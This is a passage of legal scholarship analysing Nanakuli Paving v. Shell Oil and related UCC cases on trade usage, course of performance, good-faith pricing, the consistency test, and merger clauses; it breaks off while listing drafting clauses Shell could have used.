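Nanakuli did not need to prove that the practice was universal, but it came close to doing so. Judge Hoffman called the evidence "overwhelming" and said that courts should demand usage evidence definite and widespread enough to stop one party from rewriting the contract afterwards. A party can succeed with less than overwhelming evidence, so the case gives little guidance on the minimum required, for example on whether Nanakuli would have won if one of the two rock companies had protected its customers only some of the time.

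The extent of the usage was harder to prove than its existence. Shell argued that even if the usage existed, nobody could tell whether it required the old price for a few months or for a whole committed tonnage. The difference could be large. In 1970, Shell held its old price for four months, during which Nanakuli bought 3,300 tons. If Nanakuli had bought at the same rate in 1974, four months of protection at $32 a ton would have been worth $105,600, less than half of the verdict.

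The court answered that damages need not be mathematically exact, that Nanakuli had grown since 1970, and that Chevron had protected 12,000 tons. It also cited a comment on usages whose details the trade has never settled, which entitles the party relying on the usage to at least "the minimum variation demonstrated" and lets that party ask the jury to find that the agreement includes the dominant pattern. The comment helps Nanakuli less than the court seems to have thought, because the minimum on this evidence might have been three or four months. A better answer is that, according to the testimony, the rock suppliers held the old price long enough for the paver to order what it had committed, and Bohner said Shell's extensions gave Nanakuli time to "chew up" such tonnage. A period of months was a rough way of protecting a tonnage, so the jury had good reason to measure the loss by tonnage.

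### Whose practice counts

Shell's strongest objection to the proof was that much of it came from the wrong trade, since Shell sold asphalt, not rock. Before trial, Shell asked the judge to define the trade as the purchase and sale of asphalt in Hawaii, which would have excluded both rock companies and left only Chevron. The judge instead defined it as the asphaltic paving trade in Hawaii, but he excluded the cement suppliers because pavers used too little cement for those suppliers' practice to matter.

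The Ninth Circuit held that this definition was within the judge's discretion. It relied partly on the word "or" in the Code's phrase "place, vocation or trade", which it took to mean that a usage common in a place can bind a business there even if its own trade does not follow it. The usage must be so regular that the business knew or should have known of it. Bohner's job made this requirement easy to meet. Smith testified that Bohner was in Nanakuli's offices at least weekly and sometimes helped prepare bids. Bohner also subscribed to a local construction journal and belonged to an asphalt paving institute, and his only important customer earned its income from fixed-price bids.

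The court repeatedly described these facts as unusual, and its ruling is easier to defend on those facts than on the word "or". The rock companies protected pavers from price increases because pavers could not pass them on, and that reason applied equally to asphalt. A paver whose rock supplier held its price would still lose money if its asphalt supplier raised its own.

But asphalt sellers faced a greater risk than rock sellers. Asphalt comes from petroleum, so a foreign embargo could raise its price sharply, while the price of local rock was less exposed. The court accepted this when it discussed good faith, saying that the rock companies' standards did not bind Shell in 1974 because those companies had not faced the same difficulties. It did not apply the same reasoning to usage, presumably because the question there was what the parties could expect when they signed in 1969. Even so,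 a usage that grew up among rock suppliers is weaker evidence of what price increases an asphalt supplier would agree to absorb, and Nanakuli would have had a much weaker case without Chevron.

### Course of performance or waiver

Before 1974, Shell had raised its price only twice under the 1969 contract, and both times it price protected Nanakuli. Nanakuli argued that this was a course of performance, which showed what the price term meant to the parties. Shell argued that it had merely waived the term, choosing not to enforce a right it still had.

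The current text of the Code, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), requires for a course of performance that one party have repeated occasions to perform. The other party must know how the first is performing, have an opportunity to object, and accept the performance. This test fits awkwardly with an act of generosity. Shell delivered asphalt at the old price, and Nanakuli naturally did not object to paying less, so the useful evidence is Shell's reason for charging that price.

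Shell relied on two of the drafters' comments on course of performance, both in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. Under the first, a single occasion is not enough to establish one. The court replied that there had been two occasions, the only ones that called for price protection. The second comment, which is more favorable to Shell, applies when it is hard to tell whether an act sheds light on the agreement or waives one of its terms. The drafters then prefer waiver if that is needed to keep commercial contracts flexible and to prevent surprise or hardship. The court held that this preference applies only to ambiguous acts, and that the jury could decide whether these acts were ambiguous.

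The main evidence that they were not is a short memo by Blee, who had helped negotiate the 1969 contract for Shell. In the summer of 1970, Shell announced that its price would rise from $35 to $40 on September 1, and Nanakuli protested. Blee wrote to Bohner that if Bohner could not "convince" Nanakuli to accept the new price in September, "perhaps you can bargain to leave prices the same for the balance of 1970". Blee added that this would compensate for work already committed. The court thought the need to "bargain" showed that Blee believed Nanakuli had a legal right to some protection.

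That reading is possible, and an appeal court had to give Nanakuli the benefit of it. But people also bargain over things they do not owe. Blee told Bohner to try first to persuade Nanakuli to do without price protection, which is odd if he thought the contract required it. Nanakuli's agreement also mattered a great deal to him, which is odd if he thought the contract allowed Shell to charge $40 in September, though a seller with one large customer has reason to seek agreement before using a right. The reference to committed work helps Nanakuli more than the word "bargain" does, because the other suppliers gave the same reason for protecting pavers.

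Shell made a similar argument about Smith's 1974 letters, which "requested" price protection instead of demanding it. The court was not persuaded, because companies that have worked closely for years tend to write politely even when they believe they are in the right.

### Small concessions and a large demand

The sums explain why Shell gave way in 1970 and 1971 but not in 1974.

| Increase | Old price a ton | New price a ton | Tons | Value of the protection |
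|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1970 | $35 | $40 | 3,300 | $16,500 |
| January 1971 | $40 | $44 | 1,100 | $4,400 |
| January 1974 | $44 | $76 | 7,200 (claimed) | $230,400 |

Shell's two concessions cost it $20,900 in all, and in 1974 Nanakuli was asking for eleven times that. Shell would have held its price in 1970 and 1971 if it believed it was bound to, and very probably even if it believed it was free to refuse, because $20,900 was a small amount to spend on keeping the only major customer on the island loyal. The concessions alone are therefore weak evidence of what Shell believed. Only an expensive request would have shown which belief it held, and the first was the 1974 request that led to the lawsuit.

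There is also a practical reason not to read too much into small concessions. Ben-Shahar (1999), in *Rights Eroding by Past Breach*, gives course of performance as a prominent example of how rights can erode when they are not enforced. If a $4,400 favor can later help to prove a $230,400 obligation, a careful seller will refuse the favor, or grant it only with a letter reserving its rights. The preference for waiver lets sellers grant such favors without having to protect themselves in this way.

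But a guarantee is most valuable when the loss is large. A householder whose insurer has paid two small claims does not expect it to refuse a big one. If Shell had promised to hold its price on committed work, a large increase would not excuse it from keeping that promise, and a paver who knew that protection stopped at $5 a ton could not have relied on it when bidding. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the usage had such a limit, but no witness described a supplier absorbing an increase this large. Shell's price rose by 73% in 1974, compared with 14% and 10% on the earlier occasions. Chevron's 12,000 tons show that the usage could cover a large quantity, but Judge Hoffman does not report how much Chevron's price rose.

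So the main evidence of the usage is the practice of the other suppliers, with Shell's two concessions as support. The concessions show at least that Shell knew of the practice and followed it when asked. Since other evidence had already proved the usage, the jury could reasonably count the concessions too.

Shell might have lost even if its concessions had counted as a waiver. According to the law firm Benesch, New York and most other states treat a course of performance as possible evidence that the parties have waived or modified a term. Under section 2-209 of the Code, a party who has waived a term for the future can usually restore it by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on the waiver so heavily that restoring the term would be unjust. Nanakuli had made fixed-price bids, and Shell's letter announcing the new price arrived after the price had taken effect. Shell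 would have replied that it had already given notice in 1970.

The jury's figure of $220,800 is the loss on 6,900 tons at $32 a ton, 300 tons fewer than 7,200. No reason for the $9,600 difference appears in the opinion or its footnotes. The jury rejected Nanakuli's two other claims. One was for commissions and discounts on asphalt it had to buy elsewhere, and the other was for profits on contracts it had to give up when Shell did not supply enough.

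### The letter of November 1970

On November 25, 1970, Shell sent its customers in Hawaii a letter headed "Shell's New Pricing Policy". In it, Shell said it would no longer guarantee its price for the duration of a construction project or for a fixed time. A customer who wanted a firm price had to sign a supply contract with Shell within 15 days of winning an award. Nanakuli never did this, and the trial judge seems to have set the verdict aside largely for that reason.

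The letter is Shell's best evidence, because in it Shell told Nanakuli plainly, three years before the dispute, that the practice was over. Smith admitted that he had not discussed that part of the letter with Bohner. He said there was no need, because "The price had been protected before. He knew it. We knew it."

The Ninth Circuit answered that if the 1969 agreement already included price protection, Shell could not cancel it by letter. That is correct, but it assumes the point in dispute, and the letter is some evidence that Shell did not think it had a continuing obligation. The court also noted that signing within 15 days of an award would not have solved the paver's problem, because a paver fixes its price when it bids, and Shell could raise its own price between the bid and the award. This second answer is stronger because it shows that the new procedure was not a substitute for the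 old practice.

Smith and Lennox also said they took Shell's letter to apply only to asphalt that Nanakuli might resell, since Nanakuli already had a supply contract for its own needs. It was a form letter with Nanakuli's name typed at the top, and in it Shell promised to honor existing commitments. Shell called their reading disingenuous because Nanakuli hardly ever resold asphalt. That criticism is fair, but the letter didn't fit Nanakuli's arrangement in two respects. Shell asked for a contract setting out the terms of sale, which Nanakuli already had, and it fixed the price at the date of purchase, whereas the 1969 contract fixed it at delivery.

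After sending the letter, Shell held the old price for Nanakuli again, from January to March 1971. Nanakuli could reasonably conclude that the new policy did not apply to it, but Shell could say that this second concession was plainly a favor, since it had just announced that it no longer gave such guarantees. The jury had to choose between these explanations, and the appeal court had no good reason to take that choice away from it.

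Shell repeated its announcement in a letter of November 15, 1973, but Smith testified that Nanakuli had bid all the projects in dispute well before the letter arrived. By December, Nanakuli was trying to put escalation clauses in its bids, but customers mostly rejected them. By March 1974, state and local agencies had begun to accept such clauses for paving materials. If they had done so in 1969, there would have been much less reason for the usage to exist.

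### Good faith as a second theory

Nanakuli had an alternative argument that did not require price protection to be part of the 1969 agreement. Under section 2-305 of the Code, a seller with the power to fix the price must fix it in good faith. For a merchant, that includes following reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing in the trade. Nanakuli argued that a supplier violated those standards if it raised its price without warning and charged the new price on work already bid.

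Under the official comment on that section, a posted price normally satisfies the requirement. The court said this was not a normal case, and that Nanakuli objected to how Shell introduced the increase, not to the amount. Chevron had also raised its price to $76, but it gave at least six weeks' notice, while Shell gave none. The court held that the jury could have found that Shell breached its duty of good faith both by giving no notice and by refusing to protect committed work.

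The evidence supports the first of these findings better than the second. Six weeks' notice would have let Nanakuli take some deliveries at $44, but probably not all 7,200 tons. In 1970 it had bought 3,300 tons in four months, and even at twice that rate it would have taken only about 2,500 in six weeks. If Shell's only fault was giving no notice, the damages should have been lower than the verdict. The full amount is justified on the good-faith theory only if the standard protected all the committed tonnage, and the evidence for that is the same evidence that proved the usage.

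Judge Kennedy agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit this theory. He did not want later juries to use a general idea of good faith to add price protection, or any similarly specific term, to a contract. They could add such a term only on the basis of well-established custom and usage or other "objective standards of which the parties had clear ...". He thought the evidence of custom in Nanakuli's case was largely uncontradicted, and that the jury could find that both companies knew or should have known of the practice when they made the contract. He considered these findings necessary on either theory.

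In Judge Kennedy's view, a buyer who fails to prove the usage cannot win the same price protection by calling the increase unfair. His two colleagues did not adopt this limit, and they left a little more room to argue unfairness, since they measured good faith by the standards of 1974 rather than by what the parties knew in 1969. The limit is still sensible, because almost any buyer facing a 73% increase overnight could persuade a sympathetic jury that the seller had behaved badly. A party to a written contract needs to be able to know in advance what fairness will require of it.

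## Testing the usage against the written term

Proving the usage was not enough for Nanakuli to win, because the contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". Courts agree that the express term controls unless it can reasonably be read together with the usage, but they disagree about how much conflict this consistency test allows. They apply the same test whether the usage gives a word a special sense, adds an exception to a term, or turns an obligation into an estimate.

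### Special senses, exceptions and estimates

In *Warren's Kiddie Shoppe v. Casual Slacks* (Georgia, 1969), a clothing manufacturer that had agreed to deliver in "June-Aug." made its first shipments around August 15 and argued that it had until August 31 to ship everything. The buyer answered that the phrase had a special sense in the teenage clothing trade, where it meant the largest shipments in June, a similar amount in July, and about 20% in August. The trial court granted the manufacturer summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Nanakuli* opinion, the appeal court reversed because a reasonable reader could reconcile the phrase with the usage. If the buyer proved its case, the manufacturer would still owe the same clothes over the same three months, but on a more definite timetable.

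When trade usage creates an exception, the written words keep their ordinary meaning but do not apply in certain circumstances. Price protection is one example. In another, the Pennsylvania case *Provident Tradesmens Bank v. Pemberton* (1961), a bank financed a car purchase and the dealership's president guaranteed the loan, waiving "all notices whatsoever in respect to this agreement". But lenders in the trade, including this bank, told the dealer when a car had been in a collision and had lost its insurance. The court held that the bank had to give that notice despite the waiver, which still covered other kinds of notice.

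A usage that turns a quantity into an estimate is harder to defend, because it may leave no obligation. Suppose a buyer has promised to take 1,000 tons. If the trade counts 950 tons as 1,000, the buyer must still take 950. If the trade excuses buyers during a strike, the buyer must take the full 1,000 unless there is a strike. But if the trade treats the figure as a forecast, the buyer may not have to take any, and the seller cannot know how much it has sold.

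*Southern Concrete Services, Inc. v. Mableton Contractors, Inc.* (1975), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, concerned a usage of this kind. Mableton had agreed to buy "approximately 70,000 cubic yards" of concrete at $19.60 a yard for the foundation of a power plant. It ordered only 12,542 yards, which was all the job needed. The other 57,458 yards would have cost about $1.13 million at the contract price. Southern Concrete sued for lost profits and for the cost of raw materials it had delivered to the site. Mableton wanted to prove that in this trade both quantity and price were open to renegotiation.

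Judge Edenfield excluded the evidence before trial. He accepted that "approximately" allowed slight variation, but not a fall to 12,000 yards. His best argument was that a supplier may prefer to renegotiate because lawsuits are expensive and annoy customers, even though it knows it could enforce the contract if it had to. If courts treated that reluctance to sue as an industry-wide waiver, he wrote, contracts would no longer be useful for deciding who bears the risks of the market.

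This argument applies much more strongly to estimates than to special senses. Sellers often forgive shortfalls out of goodwill, but nobody calls 1,200 rabbits a thousand as a favor to a customer. Exceptions such as price protection fall between the two.

An estimate can still commit the buyer to something, though. Section 2-306 of the Code recognizes contracts in which a buyer promises to buy whatever it requires, and such a buyer can't switch to a cheaper supplier. In a 1976 California case, *Heggblade-Marguleas-Tenneco v. Sunshine Biscuit*, the court admitted evidence of a usage in the potato-processing trade that the stated amount was only an estimate of the buyer's requirements. Mableton could have made a similar, narrower claim that a contractor's figure is an estimate of what the job will need and that the contractor must buy all of it from the supplier. Mableton had in fact bought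 all it needed from its supplier. But it claimed that the quantity did not bind either side and that the price was open too, which left almost nothing for a court to enforce.

Under the official comment to section 2-306, a buyer with a requirements contract may be able to shut down for lack of orders, but not merely to curtail its losses. This also counts against Columbia's defense, because Columbia was trying to escape a fall in the market, whereas Mableton had no more foundation to pour. Columbia's contract also did not mention requirements.

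Testing a usage against the written term is much easier when the contract mentions requirements, as it did in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Gulf Oil Corp.* (1975). Eastern had agreed to buy its "requirements" of jet fuel from Gulf at certain cities. Like other airlines, it practiced "fuel freighting", loading extra fuel where it was cheap and less where it was expensive. Gulf argued that Eastern was manipulating its requirements. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found that freighting was an established industry practice and that Gulf had accepted it for years without complaint. Eastern had once asked for 500,000 extra gallons in a month at one station, and its purchases at another had risen by more than half in a year.

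Eastern could therefore adjust its purchases in response to price, within limits. Airlines have few opportunities to freight fuel because they must keep to their schedules, and Gulf did not suggest that Eastern was taking no fuel at any station. The court applied the good-faith rule for requirements contracts. It did not need a consistency test because a buyer's requirements naturally vary, so the case gives little help to a buyer who has promised to take a fixed quantity, such as 31,000 tons.

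### How much conflict is too much?

The Ninth Circuit adopted the most generous version of the consistency test, holding that a usage fails only if it totally negates the express term. The Code lets a usage "qualify" a term, and J. H. Levie had suggested in a 1965 article that this meant cutting the term down without negating it entirely. Roger Kirst had argued that courts should follow a usage if the trade regards it as "an occasional but definite exception" to the written term. The court reasoned that a usage would totally negate Shell's posted price if it let the buyer set the price. The usage at issue, price protection, applied only when the price rose, and only to work already committed under contracts without an escalation clause.

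Kirst's test is narrower than the one the court took from him. He required that people in the trade see the usage and the term as consistent, and he had in mind an occasional exception. The court called price protection a "broad and important exception" and thought it enough that the exception did not negate the term entirely.

The idea of total negation entered the case law through disputes about side agreements, not trade usage. In *Hunt Foods v. Doliner* (1966), a written option to buy a company's stock stated no conditions, but a New York appeal court let the seller prove an understanding that the buyer would use the option only if the seller sought a higher offer. The court held that an additional term is inconsistent, and so barred, only if it contradicts or negates the writing.

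A federal court in Connecticut applied the same idea to a quantity in *Michael Schiavone & Sons v. Securalloy* (1970). The contract was for "500 Gross Ton" of stainless steel. The court let the seller try to prove an oral understanding, consistent with a trade usage, that it would supply as many tons as it could, up to 500. The Northern District of Georgia disagreed, because "up to 500" is plainly inconsistent with 500 for a buyer who needs the full amount and has to buy any shortfall elsewhere. The Georgia court seems right, since an upper limit protects the seller from having to supply more but doesn't assure the buyer of the 500 tons in the contract.

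A stricter version requires that the court be able to harmonize the usage with the term. The Seventh Circuit used this language about a course of performance in *V-M Corp. v. Bernard Distributing* (1971). A manufacturer of electronic equipment had limited its warranty in the contract but accepted the return of some goods that were not defective. The court held that the manufacturer's conduct could not be harmonized with the limits and that the limits controlled. Under this version, the judge must be able to state a reasonable meaning for the clause that includes the practice, even if some part of the term would survive anyway. That requirement is close to what the Code's wording requires.

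Judge Edenfield thought courts should also presume that the parties meant to observe their figures for price and quantity, and that a right to make major unilateral departures from them must appear expressly in the contract. The Code contains no such presumption, and Comment 2 to section 2-202 weighs against one because it treats silence as acceptance of the usage. He answered that the drafters could not have meant to allow a "full-scale attack" on a contract.

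The strictest version comes from *Division of Triple T Service, Inc. v. Mobil Oil Corp.* (1969), a decision of the Supreme Court, Westchester County, which is a trial court despite its name. Triple T ran a Mobil service station in Eastchester, New York, under a three-year lease and supply contract, both of which renewed automatically unless either side gave at least 90 days' notice before the end of a period. In April 1969 Mobil gave 97 days' notice because it wanted to turn the site into a diagnostic and repair center. The dealer, whose work had been more than satisfactory, argued that gasoline companies customarily renewed these contracts unless the dealer had seriously breached them.

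Judge Gagliardi held that the express terms "cover the entire area of termination", so the custom could not add the words "with cause". He dismissed the complaint "despite the apparent inequities" and had copies of his opinion sent to the legislature, hoping for a new statute. According to vLex, an appeal court affirmed the decision in 1970.

Judge Gagliardi treated the lease and the supply contract as a single agreement, and the Code's sales provisions do not cover a lease of land. His ruling on usage was a fallback that assumed the supply contract stood alone. He recognized that the Code had ended New York's requirement that a contract be ambiguous before custom could be considered, yet he gave the contract's clarity as a reason for excluding the custom.

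Applied literally, his test would revive the old rule about plain words. Even the clothing buyer would lose, because "June-Aug." covers the whole period of delivery. The test makes more sense if it applies only to usages that add words to a clause, not to those that define words already there.

The Ninth Circuit rejected *Triple T* and claimed that it directly conflicted with *Warrick Beverage v. Miller Brewing* (1976), an Indiana case. There the court let a beer distributor prove a custom of having only one distributor in an area. But the contract did not mention the number of distributors, so the custom filled a gap, and a judge who followed *Triple T* could have admitted it too.

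### The same two clauses under each test

Suppose Nanakuli has proved that price protection is a trade usage, and Columbia has proved that tonnages in fertilizer contracts are projections. Nanakuli's usage easily passes the total negation test because Shell still sets its own price. It fails under *Triple T* because the clause covers the price of every delivery and the usage would add "except for work already bid".

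The usage and the written term are harder to reconcile than the Ninth Circuit made them look. The clause settles both whose price applies and which day's price applies. When the court said that a total negation would let the buyer set the price, it considered only whose price applies. Price protection leaves that alone but changes the day. Smith, Nanakuli's vice-president, described the bargain as "posted price as bid", but the contract said "at time of delivery". Those words matter only when the price has changed before delivery, and a paver asks for protection when it has increased.

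But the phrase still has some effect. After an increase, Shell could charge the new price for jobs not yet bid, for jobs whose contracts let the paver pass the increase on, and for any other asphalt the paver bought. A reasonable court could read the clause as Shell's right to raise its price for new work, which would give both the term and the usage a purpose. Judge Edenfield's presumption would be a weaker obstacle here than in the concrete case because Shell's contract gave a method for finding the price rather than a figure. Nanakuli therefore probably wins on this test as well.

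The fixed minimum of 31,000 tons gives different results. Columbia loses under *Triple T*, because a stated minimum covers how little the buyer may take. It probably loses on harmonization too. A buyer takes its tonnage willingly when prices rise, so the seller needs the minimum when prices or demand fall. A usage that releases the buyer at those times removes most of the reason for having a minimum.

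Whether the usage totally negates the minimum depends on how the usage is described. If it makes the tonnage a mere projection, it leaves nothing of the minimum. If it requires the seller to match a lower offer or release the buyer, the buyer is still bound when its own sales fall but nobody undercuts the contract price. If it requires the buyer to get whatever it needs from this seller, the buyer still may not buy elsewhere. Columbia's witnesses described both of these narrower usages. Either one alone leaves the buyer a real duty, but together they would release it whenever it needed less or could pay less, which covers nearly every reason a buyer would want to get out of the contract.

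The Ninth Circuit called *Columbia Nitrogen* the leading case, so it evidently thought that even a usage that treats quantities as projections could be consistent with a fixed quantity. The tests thus give conflicting results on both clauses. Only *Triple T* clearly rules out price protection, and only the test of total negation gives Columbia a good chance.

### Does "not total negation" exclude anything?

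In practice the test excludes very little. The Ninth Circuit's example of a usage that would fail is one that lets the buyer set the price when the contract leaves it to the seller, and no one is likely to allege such a custom. The court reviewed more than a dozen cases and disagreed with both of the leading decisions that had rejected usage.

The Ninth Circuit also approved of decisions that went further than its own test. In *Chase Manhattan Bank v. First Marion Bank* (1971), other banks had agreed in writing to be repaid after Chase, under an agreement that lasted at most 18 months. The Fifth Circuit let Chase offer evidence that no bank would end such an arrangement before the debt was paid. The Ninth Circuit called this opinion "carefully reasoned", though it noted that the evidence totally contradicted the written term. Under the Ninth Circuit's own test, the 18-month limit should have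 controlled.

An Alaskan case, *A & G Construction v. Reid Brothers Logging* (1976), comes close to the same result. Under the contract, the contractor paid for crushed rock by its weight on the state's scales. Some of the rock went missing between the contractor's stockpile and the scales. Relying partly on usage, the court held that the contractor owed the supplier for all the rock delivered to the stockpile. The court did have some support in the text, since the contract mentioned a "stockpile payment price" elsewhere.

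The test is weak because almost any usage can be phrased as an exception. One could say that the buyer must take 31,000 tons except when the market falls, or that Mobil may end the contract except when the dealer has done nothing wrong. It would be better to measure how much effect the term still has in the circumstances for which the parties needed it. Mobil needed its clause mainly for dealers who were not at fault, because it would have had other remedies against a dealer who seriously broke the contract. The alleged custom would have left the clause with little effect, so Judge Gagliardi seems to have reached the right result for too broad a reason. Shell, however, needed its clause to raise prices as its costs rose over seven years, and price protection only delayed those increases.

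The Ninth Circuit defended its decision by relying on the strength of the proof. It thought the difference between *Columbia Nitrogen* and *Southern Concrete* should depend less on small variations in wording than on how well the party proves the usage and whether both sides knew of it. A good reason for this is that a trade may, as Kirst pointed out, keep using printed forms with clauses that everyone ignores. If the evidence of that is strong, enforcing the clause gives one party something neither expected.

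But this uses proof of the usage to decide whether it is consistent with the written term. Under the Code, an express term controls an inconsistent usage, however well a party has proved that usage. White and Summers wrote in their treatise that this rule "really cannot be taken at face value". The court admitted that their view conflicted with the Code's wording but thought it realistically described some of the cases.

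The court was also too quick to call the differences between the fertilizer and concrete cases very minor. One difference was that Mableton and its supplier had no earlier dealings. In its own summary of *Columbia Nitrogen*, the court treated the parties' past departures from their contracts as apparently the most important reason for that decision.

### The decided cases side by side

In a Texas case, *Modine Manufacturing v. North East Independent School District*, an air-conditioning system fell 6% short of the specified cooling capacity. The manufacturer argued that the trade accepted reasonable variations. The trial judge excluded evidence of this and the jury found against the manufacturer, but the appeal court reversed.

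| Case | Written words | Alleged usage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Warren's Kiddie Shoppe* | Delivery in "June-Aug." | Most of the goods in June and July, about 20% in August | Appeal court reversed summary judgment for the seller |
| *Modine* | Capacities "shall not be less than indicated" | Reasonable variations comply | Appeal court reversed the verdict against the manufacturer |
| *Pemberton* | Waiver of "all notices whatsoever" | Lender tells the dealer when a damaged car loses its insurance | Bank had to give the notice |
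| *Schiavone* | "500 Gross Ton" | Seller supplies what he can, up to 500 tons | Seller could try to prove it at trial |
| *Southern Concrete* | "approximately 70,000 cubic yards" | Quantity and price are open to renegotiation | Judge excluded the evidence |
| *Triple T* | Either side may end the contract on 90 days' notice before a period ends | Company renews unless the dealer is at fault | Judge dismissed the complaint |
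| *Eastern Air Lines* | Buyer's fuel "requirements" | Airlines load more fuel where it is cheap | No breach by the buyer |

In three of these cases, *Warren's*, *Modine* and *Schiavone*, and also in *Columbia Nitrogen*, the party relying on the usage won only the chance to present it. A count of decisions "for" usage therefore overstates how often a usage has changed what someone owed.

*Modine* is the closest to the horse meat case, because "shall not be less than" sounds as firm as "minimum 50%". But 6% is much larger than the protein allowance, and such a shortfall is easier to measure, so the manufacturer would have needed good evidence that buyers accepted it.

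The courts on each side of the argument disagree less than they appear to. The Northern District of Georgia cited both *Modine* and *Warren's* as proper uses of custom, so it accepted that usage can change the effect of clear words but objected to the size of the change in its own case, where Mableton ordered 82% less than the stated quantity. No case in the table shows where the limit is between 6% and 82%, and a percentage would be a poor guide anyway, because a 20% variation might be normal for a harvest and absurd for a number of trucks.

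*Schiavone* is the hardest of the seven to justify. If the seller could truthfully say that he had found only 50 tons, the buyer would have had to accept a tenth of what the contract promised. The seller's side agreement may have been real, and a court that heard the evidence might still have rejected it. But the court allowed the evidence because the side agreement did less than negate the written term, and that reasoning would let almost any seller turn a fixed quantity into a promise to use his best efforts.

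### Judge or jury

Courts also disagree about who applies the test. In *Columbia Nitrogen*, consistency was a condition of admitting the evidence, so the judge had to decide it first. The Ninth Circuit held that usage is always admissible and that inconsistency is "a jury question". It called the contrary view in *Triple T* an incorrect reading of the Code.

The Code's text supports the Ninth Circuit on admitting evidence of usage. Section 2-202 requires additional terms from side agreements to be "consistent" but does not use that word about usage. The rule that express terms control an inconsistent usage determines which prevails, but it does not require the judge to exclude evidence of the usage. This does not mean that a jury must always decide which prevails. The Code makes the existence and scope of a usage questions of fact, but not its consistency with the contract, which depends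 partly on what the written words can mean.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion leaves the judge more power than "always admissible" suggests. It quotes with approval a test from an earlier case about shipping documents, which admits evidence relevant to proving a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible". The judge has to decide whether the words can bear that meaning before the jury hears the witnesses. The opinion also quotes Kirst's view that a judge may exclude evidence that shows no regular practice, or that concerns a practice the trade does not apply to the facts in dispute. Kirst also thought a judge should understand the commercial background before concluding that no jury could find the usage consistent, which implies that a judge may sometimes reach that conclusion.

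In practice, the two rules differ mainly in timing. Under the Fourth Circuit's rule, a judge can end the argument about usage before trial from a summary of the evidence, as Judge Edenfield did. Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, the judge should normally hear the evidence and take the question from the jury only if just one answer is reasonable. A party whose contract wording clearly favors it therefore finds it much harder to get summary judgment under the Ninth Circuit's rule, because a dispute over the usage is factual, and a dispute over its effect on the contract may be too.

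Whether a jury will hear evidence of a usage affects how much a case is worth. Suppose a seller claims $500,000 from a buyer whose only defense is a usage, and a trial would cost each side $100,000. If the judge has excluded the usage, the buyer should settle for nearly the full amount. If a jury will hear it and has a 40% chance of accepting it, the seller can expect $300,000 from a trial, or $200,000 after costs, and the buyer can expect to lose $400,000 including costs. Both would then do better to settle for any amount between $200,000 and $400,000. The buyer saves at least $100,000 because the jury could hear the usage, even though it would probably have rejected it.

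If a judge wrongly excludes evidence of a trade usage, the parties may face a second trial, as Columbia and Royster did. The trial judge in Hawaii doubted Nanakuli's case from the start, but he wanted a jury verdict in case an appeal court reversed him. The Ninth Circuit did reverse him, and it could reinstate the jury's award without a second trial. Letting the jury decide first is more sensible when a judge thinks a usage probably conflicts with the contract but isn't certain, though the party relying on the written words still has to pay for a full trial before the judge can rule in its favor.

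## Shutting a usage out of the contract

A company that dislikes a trade usage can avoid most of that expense by excluding the usage when it signs the contract. Many companies think they have already done so because their standard form contains a merger clause. According to LexisNexis' *The Misunderstood but Critically Important Merger Clause*, the wording of these clauses varies, but they always state that the parties have made each other no promises beyond those in the document. Royster and Shell both had merger clauses, but on appeal neither clause kept out evidence of unwritten practice.

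The reason is the layout of section 2-202, as shown in the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/2-202*. (Illinois has changed "writing" to "record" since June 2024, as New York has.) A merger clause can keep out additional agreed terms under paragraph (b), because it is evidence that the parties meant the writing to be complete. It has no effect on paragraph (a), which admits trade usage and has no exception for complete writings. If the mill's salesman promised the bakery free delivery and the contract has a merger clause, the bakery will probably be unable to prove the promise, but the mill can still prove that everyone in the region treats 95 sacks as 100.

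### The boilerplate in the two contracts

Royster relied on a clause that began "No verbal understanding will be recognized by either party hereto" and provided that the contract "expresses all the terms and conditions of the agreement". The Fourth Circuit answered that usage and course of dealing are not the same as verbal understandings, terms or conditions.

That is right about verbal understandings, since a custom can exist in the fertilizer trade without these two companies discussing it, but it is less convincing about terms. Under the Code, the parties' agreement includes trade usage, and White and Summers describe usages in their treatise as sources that "may themselves constitute contract terms". If the tonnages were projections, that was an important term, and both companies had signed a statement that the writing contained all the terms.

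The court's better reason was that the drafters had given usage its own paragraph. The court concluded that judges should not exclude usage based on "stereotyped language that makes no specific reference" to it.

Shell's form had two relevant clauses, and the trial judge in Hawaii relied on both when he excluded the companies' dealings before 1969. Paragraph E was an ordinary merger clause. The Ninth Circuit held that the clause showed at most that the writing was complete, which would exclude additional terms but not prior dealings. The court doubted that boilerplate could show even that. Under comment 3 to section 2-202, a judge should keep an alleged term from the jury if the parties would "certainly" have put it in the document had they agreed to it. The court thought Shell would hardly have wanted to put in writing the promise Lennox described, never to charge more than Chevron.

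Paragraph H came closer to what Shell needed because it mentioned dealings. It appeared in a section on remedies and waivers, and it prevented dealings or waivers from affecting "Shell's right to require specific performance of buyer's obligations". The Ninth Circuit considered this too narrow to exclude dealings for every purpose, which would take "a clear intent to contract with no reference whatsoever to such evidence". Although Shell could have replied that paying the posted price was one of the buyer's obligations, Nanakuli was suing over what Shell owed, and a clause protecting one of the seller's remedies is an odd place for a rule about what the price means.

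The court didn't need these remarks for its decision, since it reinstated the verdict on the evidence the jury had heard. They also concern course of dealing rather than usage, because the judge had let the jury hear about usage. They are still a good guide to how the court would treat a clause about usage, because comment 2 applies the phrase "carefully negated" to both.

### Three clauses Shell could have written

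The drafters' comments, as printed by the Hawaii State Legislature, give no example of wording that carefully negates a trade usage. By contrast, section 2-316 of the Code describes wording that is enough to disclaim an implied warranty that goods are of ordinary quality. Kraus and Walt (1999), in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*, mention that a statute could offer a similar menu of wording for excluding usage.

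Without one, a drafter has to learn from wording that failed. The bank's form in *Pemberton* waived notices and made liability "absolute and unconditional", but it did not exclude the custom of notifying dealers about lost insurance, because it did not refer to that custom specifically. The ruling was strict, because the earlier contracts had expressly required such notice and the new form did not. Kirst thought new wording could show that the parties had agreed to abandon an old practice. In *Modine*, the Texas case about cooling capacity, the words "shall not be less than indicated" were not a careful negation either. Emphatic wording about the subject of a usage is evidently not enough if it doesn't mention the usage.

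Suppose that Shell had considered all this in 1969. It could have proposed any of these clauses:

1. "This document is the entire agreement between Shell and Nanakuli. There are no other promises or understandings."
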